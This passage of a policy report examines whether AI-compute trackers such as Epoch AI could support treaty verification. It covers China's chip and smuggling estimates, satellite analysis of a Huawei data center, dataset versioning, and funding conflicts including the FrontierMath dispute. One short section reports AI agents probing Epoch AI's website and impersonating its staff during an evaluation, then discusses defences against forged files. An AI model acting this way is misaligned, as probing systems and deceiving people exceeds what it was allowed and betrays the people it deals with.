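Halving the assumed 2025 price of Cambricon's small chips would double the estimated number sold but lower the count of Siyuan 590s by only 7%. The assumed speed of the Siyuan 590 matters more. Epoch AI counts each one as 0.26 H100-equivalents, based on a press report of its 8-bit speed, but another reported specification, for 16-bit speed, would give about 0.35.

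Epoch AI's sales data leave out China's other chipmakers. The first part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, lists eight of them, including units of Alibaba and Baidu. Together they have sold about a million chips, but the chips are much slower than an H100 and add up to only 160,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 1% of the world's AI compute, so leaving it out barely affects a world total. But it is 18% of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, which is too much to ignore when checking China's declaration.

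### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

ChinaTalk's estimate also includes chips from abroad and chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
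| Rented or built abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most certain because the sellers are publicly traded companies that report their sales. About half the total is 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Each counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

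Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips are smuggled by looking at both ends of the trade. At the export end, it adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted from legal buyers. The total is about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of it. In one, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

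Epoch AI then lowers the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment has the larger effect. Suppose that 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China. The true total would be 1.5 million if investigators detect 10% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they detect 25%, and less than 190,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

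Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds chips that bypass the dealers. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, because reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found between 70 and 100. Sales per dealer are far less certain, and its estimates range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

Evidence from the export end gives a central estimate of 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and evidence from the Chinese end gives 700,000. Epoch AI combines them into an estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its ownership data included no smuggled chips until April 30, 2026, according to its changelog.

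Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). ChinaTalk used the 140,000 figure as its starting point, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the method. A single news story can also change the estimates. ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro charges became public.

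Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China's customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the same prices and mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, because customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods traveling through a third country. But the Chinese government would find it hard to dismiss the gap as American guesswork, since one of the two figures comes from its own customs data.

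C4ADS (2026), a report by a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also used trade data, along with six months of government records. It counted only chips the documents explicitly mention and concluded that its total was almost certainly too low.

Rented chips are the hardest to count. Chinese companies can generally use chips in foreign data centers without breaking US export rules, and cloud providers don't disclose how much computing power they rent to these companies. ChinaTalk added up the known projects, then multiplied the total to allow for projects nobody had found. The largest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and Oracle. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million, and concludes that nobody outside the industry knows the true figure.

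Under the MIRI draft, chips rented in Malaysia would belong in Malaysia's register, not China's. But if an agreement limited how much compute each country's developers could use, a treaty body would have to get the providers' customer records.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checks the total by estimating how much compute China's AI companies need for training and for serving users, and also arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two authors worked separately, but the second admits to a lot of guesswork, and two estimates this uncertain could agree by chance.

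### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Satellites can photograph China as easily as the United States, so satellite images should be the fairest way to compare the two countries. Epoch AI's most detailed Chinese example is a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips.

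Builders began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. Only two of the zones later had enough cooling equipment to suggest AI chips. Epoch AI used its cooling model, company statements and the likely chips (Huawei's 910B and 910C) to estimate each building's capacity. It judged when a building had opened by checking whether the fans on its cooling towers were turning. Satellite cameras usually record each color a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan leaves colored smudges in the image.

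| Building | Start of operation | Main evidence | Campus IT power | Campus H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | Building complete, fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | Fans turning, cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | Fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | Local government notice | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| 6 | February 2028 (projection) | Pace of earlier buildings | 351 MW | 141,000 |

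Turning fans show that a building is producing heat, but not that all its chips are installed. The dates are also only when the images were taken, so Building 5, which was unfinished on May 12 and running on August 18, could have opened at any time in those 98 days. The MIRI draft would require China to update its register at least every 90 days, and these images could not show whether an update had come on time.

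Epoch AI based its estimate for Building 2 on a local government's announcement that the building had completed an acceptance filing around September 23, and allowed three more months for installing the servers.

Epoch AI also assumes the buildings are not full. It multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the campus's full capacity for AI at up to 286 megawatts. Taking 76% of that gives 217 megawatts, almost exactly the figure the table gives once Building 2 opens.

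The estimate depends heavily on the occupancy rate, which the images can't confirm. If Huawei's three working buildings were full, they would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Huawei may well fill its buildings faster than other companies in the zone fill theirs. A treaty body could determine the occupancy rate by inspecting the buildings, or it could ask Huawei for its server inventory.

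Horinger has 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips need much more electricity for the same work. China would therefore have a reason to prefer a limit in H100-equivalents to one in megawatts.

Huawei's campuses at Horinger and Wuhu together have about 134,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had made about 710,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips by the end of 2025, and Huawei has made many more since. More than four fifths of Huawei's computing capacity must therefore be elsewhere.

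### Hidden names and rounded numbers

Chinese documents can reveal other sites. Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centers that would use 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in investment approvals, tenders and company filings, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. One county in Xinjiang accounted for 80,500 of the chips. The companies may never have obtained them. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the US intelligence firm Strider and the US think tank SCSP, cites a Chinese state-affiliated institute that counted more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. Epoch AI's list has 96 sites worldwide, though it leaves out most small ones.

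Researchers who publish what they find in such documents risk losing access to them. Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese systems in its GPU Clusters dataset and rounds their figures to one significant digit. Epoch says in its documentation that it does this "to protect our public data sources" and to make owners less likely to remove information. It began doing so after reports that China had become less open because American think tanks were writing more about it. Trusted researchers may ask for the full data.

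The reason for withholding the clusters' identities and rounding their chip counts is understandable, but the resulting data would be nearly useless in a dispute. A cluster listed with 10,000 chips could have between 9,500 and almost 15,000. China could not respond to a claim about a cluster it could not identify, and other governments could not check the claim either.

The dataset was also a weak basis for comparing the two countries. Epoch AI estimated that it covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used it to estimate that the United States had 75% of performance and China 15%. Epoch AI believes the dataset is broadly representative, but if it missed a larger share of China's clusters than of America's, China's true share of performance was higher.

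Epoch AI's newer list of data centers names Horinger and Wuhu. An owner can't delete a satellite image, so naming the sites puts less of the evidence at risk. But Epoch AI still needed a local government notice and a reported occupancy rate for Horinger, and officials could stop publishing both. If a treaty body cited a Chinese tender or notice in an accusation, it might find fewer the following year.

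### China's official figures

Chinese officials publish national totals in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second. The figure announced at the 2025 China Computing Power Conference was 788 EFLOPS by June 2025, at 16-bit precision, according to Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so:

788×10^18 ÷ 989×10^12 = about 800,000 H100-equivalents

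A later official figure for China's AI compute, 1,590 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, is twice as high. It comes from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, cited in a reader's comment below ChinaTalk's article. At 16-bit precision, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimates for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, so the two totals seem to agree quite well.

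But the official figures don't fit together. If both use 16-bit speeds, China added about 810,000 H100-equivalents in six months, much more than Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in all of 2025. IDC had projected only 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of the year. If the later figure uses 8-bit speeds, at which chips are rated about twice as fast, it equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the same as the earlier figure, and China added almost nothing. Neither seems likely, so the officials may have changed what they count.

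An older target is even harder to compare, and converting it into AI chips makes little sense, because it was for national computing capacity as a whole. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China aimed to have 300 EFLOPS of capacity by 2025, at 32-bit precision. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the target would equal 4.5 million H100s, more than twice the outside estimates of AI chips in the country.

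Official and outside figures could also differ for other reasons. An official total might count a data center's full design capacity, while Epoch AI counts only 76% of Horinger's. The central government has encouraged local governments to build ahead of demand, which gives those governments a reason to report high numbers. According to Tao, data centers with state support must now use only Chinese chips, so their owners have a reason not to report foreign ones. Because these incentives push in opposite directions, the errors could offset each other and produce a correct national total from incorrect reports.

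The treaty body could check China's declaration against an official Chinese total if officials explained what number format the total uses, which types of chips it covers and how it treats unfinished sites. The total would still not be independent evidence about China.

### One standard for both countries

Trackers already treat China and the United States differently. Epoch AI uses a lower size threshold for data centers outside the United States than for those inside it. Its ownership data list the largest American cloud companies by name but group Chinese customers together, according to the dataset's announcement. Both choices are sensible for research, but they would make it hard to hold the two governments to the same rule.

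The uncertainty differs even more. The top of Epoch AI's 90% interval was 1.4 times the bottom for Nvidia's Hopper sales in the third quarter of 2024, but it is 5.5 times the bottom for chips smuggled into China. Suppose a treaty body questioned a declaration only if it fell outside the interval. China could then declare 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents when it had 660,000, hiding 370,000, or a third of the capacity of Colossus 2. The same rule would apply to both countries but give China much more room to cheat.

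It would be better to apply the same standard of proof to both countries, and make up for missing data with inspections, than to lower the standard for China. A lower standard would be unfair because the uncertainty comes partly from American companies and cloud providers that don't disclose their customers. The treaty body could ask each tracker for a separate coverage estimate for each country and send more inspectors where coverage was lower. It could also buy satellite images of large sites in both countries on the same schedule.

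The agreement could also require chipmakers in both countries to publish the same kinds of sales figures. Epoch AI could count Cambricon's chips to within a few percent because the company reported its unit sales. If Huawei published its sales by chip model, nobody would need to choose between SemiAnalysis's and Bernstein's estimates.

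## Can an outsider reproduce the figures and cite a fixed version?

A government could check a figure that a treaty body had cited against it only if it had the tracker's data and code, the sources behind each entry, the exact version cited and a log of later changes. Epoch AI's three main datasets compare as follows.

| Test | AI Models | AI Chip Sales | AI Data Centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
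| Open code | Partly (estimates from test scores) | Partly (Nvidia, Google and AMD) | Published formulas |
| Archived sources | Partly (a field for archived links) | Source notes, no archive field | Sources described for each site |
| Dated releases with permanent identifiers | No | No | No |
| Log of changed values | No, as of May 2026 | Yes, with causes | Yes, automatic |

### Data, code and sources

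A Creative Commons license lets anyone copy and republish these datasets if they credit Epoch AI. A treaty body could therefore attach the full data to its finding, which it usually couldn't do with an analyst's paid workbook.

Less of the code is public. For Nvidia, Google and AMD chips, Epoch AI publishes its calculations as notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) in a repository called ai-chip-counts. An American official who thought Epoch AI had assumed the wrong profit margin for Broadcom could change the number, rerun the simulation and see how the TPU count changed. But the official couldn't tell from the code whether the original assumption was good. When Epoch AI revised its TPU assumptions in January 2026, it listed the new ones in detail but gave only "expert feedback" as the reason, without naming the experts.

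Chinese officials would have less to rerun, because Epoch AI's Huawei figures combine analysts' estimates. In a note to the table behind *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Epoch AI describes the intervals for Huawei's chip numbers as "relatively unprincipled". The table also lists exactly 100,000 Ascend 910B chips for each of the first three quarters of 2024, because Epoch AI divided a yearly estimate by four.

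The same shortcut put 125,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in the first quarter of 2024, although You and colleagues write that the chip only became available late that year. The shortcut doesn't affect the yearly totals, but a treaty body should not cite these quarterly figures as evidence of when a company received its chips.

Epoch AI's published dataset on chip users includes every intermediate quantity along with the final estimates. A company that disputed its total could find the step where its own records differ from Epoch's.

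Epoch AI reports that 99% of entries in its models database link to a source and 45% have notes on training compute. Web pages can change or disappear, so a link may not be enough a few years later. DataHub, which hosts a copy of the database, lists a field for archived links. Epoch AI's guide to the fields omits it, so an outsider would have to open the data and count how many entries have an archived source.

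### Why an access date is not enough

Epoch AI asks users of *Data on AI Models* (2025) and *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) to include the access date when citing either dataset. Neither suggested citation includes a version number or a permanent identifier. In late November 2026, the download page for the models database offered four files, last updated between November 16 and 24, and listed no older versions.

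An access date may not identify which version of a dataset someone used. Epoch AI's staff edited rows of the chip data at 17:14, 18:00, 18:19 and 20:04 on January 28, 2026, so two people who looked at the table that day could have seen different numbers. The suggested citation for the chip data is also misleading, because it gives the date as January 2025, a year before the dataset's launch.

Definitions change too. In June 2026, Epoch AI's database classed a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute at release. By November, it had to be among the top five. Epoch AI also used to count a model with more than 1,000 citations as highly cited, and therefore notable, but by June it required more than 5,000. An agreement that applied to "frontier models as listed by Epoch AI" would have stopped covering some models without any government agreeing to the change.

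Someone can replace the file at a permanent web address, so the address alone doesn't guarantee a fixed version. DataHub offers permanent addresses for its copy, which dates from March 19, 2026. It lists about 21,600 rows for all models, while Epoch AI counted only 3,545 models in June. DataHub probably counted lines of text, since a long note can run over several lines. The copy may be accurate, but a treaty body that relied on it would have to explain the discrepancy.

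### What the logs record

As of May 2026, Epoch AI's log for the models database had three entries in two years. All three were about documentation or presentation, such as clearer field descriptions and a new column order. The May 2025 entry also lists a new formula for the power used in training, which must have changed some of the figures, but it includes no old or new values.

The database records when someone last changed each row. Airtable, the software that holds the data, fills in this time automatically, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older version of the documentation. A reader can tell from the date that something in the row changed, but not whether it was the compute estimate or the spelling of an author's name.

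The chip sales log is much more useful. It gives the cause and size of the TPU and Trainium2 revisions in early 2026. It also records the bug in the Nvidia code, which outsiders might never have noticed because the total hardly changed. But the log gives only overall changes, so a reader who wants the old TPU figure for a given quarter needs an old copy of the data.

Epoch AI's log for the ownership data is less consistent. In the entry for April 15, 2026, Epoch AI explained the double counting of Oracle's chips and gave its size. In the April 30 entry, it noted only that it had added estimates of chips smuggled into China. It didn't give the number or show which other owners' totals fell as a result, details that China would ask for.

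Epoch AI's automatic log for data centers shows old and new values for individual sites. This is the best example for a treaty body to follow, because nobody has to decide whether a change is important enough to mention. But someone still has to write down the reason. When Epoch AI changed the method behind its Capabilities Index in November 2026, it published the reason and the approximate size of the change, about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

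A complete entry for the Trainium2 revision would give the date, the old and new totals, the source (Amazon's announcement) and the type of change (new information, not a mistake).

### Recovering a figure from January 2026

On January 8, 2026, Epoch AI announced that the world's AI chips had reached the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Its later estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. If a treaty body had cited the first figure in a report, a government could now use the second to argue that Epoch AI had missed a quarter of the world's chips.

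The announcement gives neither an exact total nor the date the count ended. The closest copy of the data is the January 28 table, whose rows add up to about 18.1 million H100-equivalents. The body would have to reconstruct what happened between the announcement and that table.

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Announcement, January 8 | More than 15 million |
| Changes by January 28, including the TPU revision | Up to +3.1 million |
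| Table, January 28 | 18.1 million |
| Trainium2 correction, March 23 | −0.7 million |
| Other changes | About +2.6 million |
| Later estimate for the end of 2025 | About 20 million |

Part of the first increase may come from a difference in dates. In the January 28 table, 16.5 million of the 18.1 million H100-equivalents are from before October 2025. If the announcement also counted only chips from before October, at most 1.5 million of the increase is left to explain. The TPU revision could account for much of that. For example, if the TPU total had been 2.2 million H100-equivalents before the revision, a 36% rise would have added 0.8 million.

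The later increase of 2.6 million probably comes mostly from sales that companies had not yet reported in January. The table has only 1.6 million H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025, well below that year's quarterly average of more than 2.5 million, so the data for that quarter were almost certainly incomplete. Epoch AI has also added Cambricon since January, but Cambricon's data center chips from 2025 come to only about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

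Most of the difference therefore seems to come from new information, which would make the government's accusation unfair. But this is an inference from a rounded announcement and a table published three weeks later. To prove it, the treaty body would need the data file and code from January 8 and a log entry for every later change.

The code repository may help an outsider cite a fixed version, since public repositories normally keep earlier versions of their files. Even with the right version, a rerun might not match the published figures exactly, because the results of Epoch AI's simulations vary slightly unless the code fixes the starting point of the random draws. A rerun would also omit Amazon's chips, because Epoch AI estimated them without a simulation.

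### How Epoch AI checks its entries

Epoch AI's staff follow news coverage, AI companies' releases and benchmark results to find new models. They aim to add the most prominent ones within days, but others can take months. They only include models that have reliable documentation. If a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI usually includes the one that used the most compute, which suits a treaty body checking a compute limit.

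Some choices depend on judgment. For example, staff may mark a model as notable even if it meets none of the specific criteria. Two careful outsiders following the same rules could therefore produce different lists of notable models, so a treaty body would do better to start from the full database.

Epoch AI also uses a language model to fill in one field, the number format used in training. Epoch AI reports that it tested the results on 192 models and found errors in 4%, or about eight. Given the sample size, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

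If Epoch AI estimated compute from chip time, confusing 8-bit with 16-bit number formats could double or halve the result. At an error rate of 4%, two of 50 models close to a threshold would have the wrong format. A person could check 50 entries in a few days, and a treaty body should insist on that check before citing any of them.

Many of the largest known corrections came from people outside Epoch AI, including Amazon and the experts who commented on the TPU and data center estimates. Epoch AI invites readers to report mistakes by email. This works well when a company or an expert is willing to help, but few outsiders know enough about Huawei's sales to correct the estimates, and those who do may have good reasons to keep quiet.

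For the few estimates that a finding depends on, the treaty body could ask a second researcher to redo the work from the sources without seeing the first result. If the two results differed widely, the body would learn, before the accused government pointed it out, how much the figure depended on one person's judgment.

### Protecting the files

A tracker's files would also become a target if governments acted on them. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (Epoch AI, November 13, 2026) reports that AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff in October 2026. The three events involved a company called Trajectory Labs and took place during a third party's evaluation of how AI models behave. Epoch AI reported that the agents accessed no private data.

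The agents were part of a test, but a government that wanted to escape an accusation could try similar methods. Someone posing as an Epoch AI researcher could send the treaty body a "corrected" file with lower numbers for one country. An accused government could also claim that intruders had altered the data, and the body would need a way to disprove this.

Epoch AI could make such forgeries easy to detect by signing each release. Its software would calculate a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and sign it with a secret key. Changing even one digit in the file would change the hash, and the signature would no longer match. Anyone could check the signature with the matching public key, so the treaty body could reject a forged file even if the email looked convincing.

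A signature does not protect against an intruder who changes a number before Epoch AI signs the file. To catch that, Epoch AI would need a record of who opened and edited the data. The January 28 table names the last person to edit each row and gives the time to the second. A full record would also keep the earlier edits and the values they replaced. Epoch AI would have to store this record where an intruder with edit access to the data could not change it.

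### What fixed versions would cost

Storing daily copies of the data would cost almost nothing. DataHub's four files of model data total 8.8 megabytes, so a year of daily copies would take up about 3.2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Zenodo, a free archive run by CERN, gives each version of a dataset its own permanent identifier. The license allows the treaty body to deposit the copies there itself if Epoch AI does not.

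Staff time would cost more. The models database has 3,690 entries with links. At five minutes each, saving a copy of every source would take one person about 310 hours, or eight weeks, though software could do much of it faster. Explaining changed values would be ongoing work. If Epoch AI changed 20 important figures a week and spent 15 minutes explaining each, that would take five hours a week.

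Copyright is a harder problem because Epoch AI can't freely republish news articles or the satellite images it buys. It could give the treaty body private copies under an agreement with the publishers, much as IPCC authors file copies of sources that aren't public. The accused government's experts would need access to the same copies.

Epoch AI could publish a fixed version of its data every three months for official use and keep updating the daily version for everyone else. A treaty body would then cite figures up to three months old, which is acceptable for a world chip total but could be too old for a data center about to open.

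Several scientific databases already keep their old versions available. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts deaths in armed conflicts, and V-Dem, which rates how democratic countries are, both number their versions. Governments have strong reasons to dispute their figures. The Protein Data Bank, an archive of the structures of biological molecules, gives every entry a permanent identifier and a revision history, and it keeps the earlier version when a researcher replaces a structure with a better one.

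## Who pays for AI measurement, and what conflicts follow?

Archiving a dataset costs little, but collecting the data takes researchers, satellite images and years of steady funding. Epoch AI publishes every donation of $70,000 or more. Nearly all the money has come from one charity, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025).

| Year | From Coefficient Giving | From other listed donors | Coefficient Giving's share |
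|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.0 million | None | 100% |
| 2023 | $7.1 million | $0.1 million | 99% |
| 2024 | $4.1 million | $0.1 million | 98% |
| 2025 | $8.6 million | $1.4 million | 86% |
| 2026 | $26.1 million | $0.6 million | 98% |
| Total | $47.8 million | $2.2 million | 96% |

The table leaves out a 2025 grant from Schmidt Sciences, for which Epoch AI gives no amount. Some grants fund a particular dataset. In March 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million for the public list of data centers.

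Epoch AI also sells research and briefings. Its clients have included four leading AI developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI), the EU AI Office, the British government, and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Epoch AI names the clients and describes the work but doesn't publish the prices, and it may omit jobs worth less than $30,000. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much of its income comes from the companies it tracks. Epoch AI says it charges at least as much as industry consultants and seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Some of its advice to governments stays private.

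METR has not accepted money from AI companies. It names many of its donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, but does not say how much each gave. This list may be incomplete, because METR's confidentiality policy covers some information about funding and relationships with AI labs (METR, 2026). A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the EU AI Office. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which also supported the research institute RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

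The commercial trackers depend on customers instead of donors. SemiAnalysis sells its models to companies and investors, and LMArena, now called Arena, sells evaluations. The Stanford AI Index belongs to a university institute, but it has paid Epoch AI, which Coefficient Giving largely funds, for research on the cost of AI development.

### Money from the companies being measured

LMArena has the most direct conflict, because it sells services to the companies it ranks. AI labs and other businesses buy detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that this service reached $100 million in annualized revenue within eight months. LMArena's chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. A lab that disliked its ranking could therefore quickly stop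 buying.

Companies can also help design the tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a cybersecurity index with Nvidia, IBM and two smaller firms as partners, combining open tests with tests the partners contributed. Nvidia and IBM both release their own AI models. A partner could contribute a test that suited its models without anyone altering a score.

METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it describes this free use as significant. If a company withdrew free access, METR would have to pay for it or do less testing. Some of METR's work also needs access that companies don't sell. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold its equity, but Anthropic still chooses which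 evaluators get access.

A change of ownership can create a conflict of interest. The Information reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. A few months earlier, Hugging Face had published an analysis of which chips AI developers disclose using. If the sale goes through, a treaty body that relied on updates to that analysis would get them from a subsidiary of the largest AI chipmaker.

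### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-documented conflict concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and made an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems and has access to the questions and answers, except for a set of 50 for which it gets only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it can't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

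Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. OpenAI's marketing featured o3's score of 25.2% on the benchmark, against a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers.

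In January 2025, an Epoch AI contractor complained about this on LessWrong. According to The Decoder's summary of the post, more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret without knowing that OpenAI would have a copy.

Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch AI said in a clarification that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some of them, though not systematically.

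Some critics objected that mathematicians might have refused to take part if they had known. Others were more concerned that OpenAI could test experimental models on the problems as often as it liked, while its rivals could not. Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Such a promise is hard to enforce, and even if OpenAI kept it, the company could still use the scores to decide which experimental models to develop further.

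The 50 problems with secret answers are only a partial remedy. A model that solves a quarter of such problems on average could easily solve anywhere from 7 to 19 of the 50 by chance, so the set would probably expose a company that had memorized the other answers, but not one with a modest advantage. Epoch AI was also still finishing the set in January, so it could not have used these problems to check o3's score in December.

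In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure of 25.2%. This shows that Epoch AI was willing to publish an unflattering result about a client. It doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false, because OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different set of problems.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. It now lists OpenAI's commissions on its website, including two more in 2026. Google DeepMind also paid Epoch AI in 2026 to test a mathematics system on FrontierMath, even though OpenAI owns the core problems. A treaty body should not accept a dataset if a sponsor can keep its role secret, as OpenAI could until December 2024.

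### Investors and donors

Money can also come from investors in the companies being measured. In October 2026, LMArena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025. Each firm could gain or lose far more from that earlier investment than from LMArena.

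Epoch AI's donors include Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs a hedge fund focused on AI. Their listed donations come to $800,000, less than 2% of the total. Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these investments will do well if AI advances quickly, which is when its work matters most. But it publishes estimates of chip sales, which can affect share prices. A treaty body could reasonably ask Epoch AI to sell those stocks.

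Coefficient Giving's money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. They can no longer profit from that stake personally, but the vehicle will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Coefficient Giving may soon get more money from AI companies' staff. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes it as a favorite of Anthropic executives and predicts that it will be a main channel for donations after Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If Anthropic staff then funded part of Epoch AI's grants this way, Epoch's donor list would still name only "Coefficient Giving", so a treaty body would have to ask who funds Coefficient Giving.

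Donors can have policy views as well as investments. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. Epoch AI started in 2022 with a single grant from Coefficient Giving, and it aimed to support better governance of AI, partly by studying what could influence AI's progress. It now describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, and it does not lobby or make policy recommendations.

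China could still object that Americans who favor controls on AI had paid for the evidence against it. The treaty body could respond by showing how Epoch AI calculated a figure, but it would have more trouble defending the choice of what to study, because donors can decide which datasets exist. If donors pay to study smuggling into China but not unreported chips in the United States, the evidence will be lopsided even if they don't influence any of the estimates.

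### Staff who move to AI companies

In April 2025, three months after apologizing for FrontierMath, Besiroglu left Epoch AI with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces for training AI models and aims to eventually automate all work. Its investors included Friedman, who had funded the FrontierMath pilot, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

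Researchers who plan such a company have reason to stay on good terms with AI developers, its likely customers. They may also choose research that will later help the company. There is no evidence that any of the three researchers changed an Epoch AI estimate for this reason. A treaty body could reduce the risk by barring people who work on its figures from joining or selling to the companies concerned for a year or two afterward.

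Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, found many links of this kind among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and worked for a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman argues that placing a charity between AI investors and evaluators does not make evaluators independent, and asks whether people would accept the same arrangement from oil companies.

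Personal ties are harder to list. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes this statement and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. METR's conflict policy sets a sensible test, but METR applies it to itself. Its staff consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading about every conflict behind it.

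### Has funding changed a published figure?

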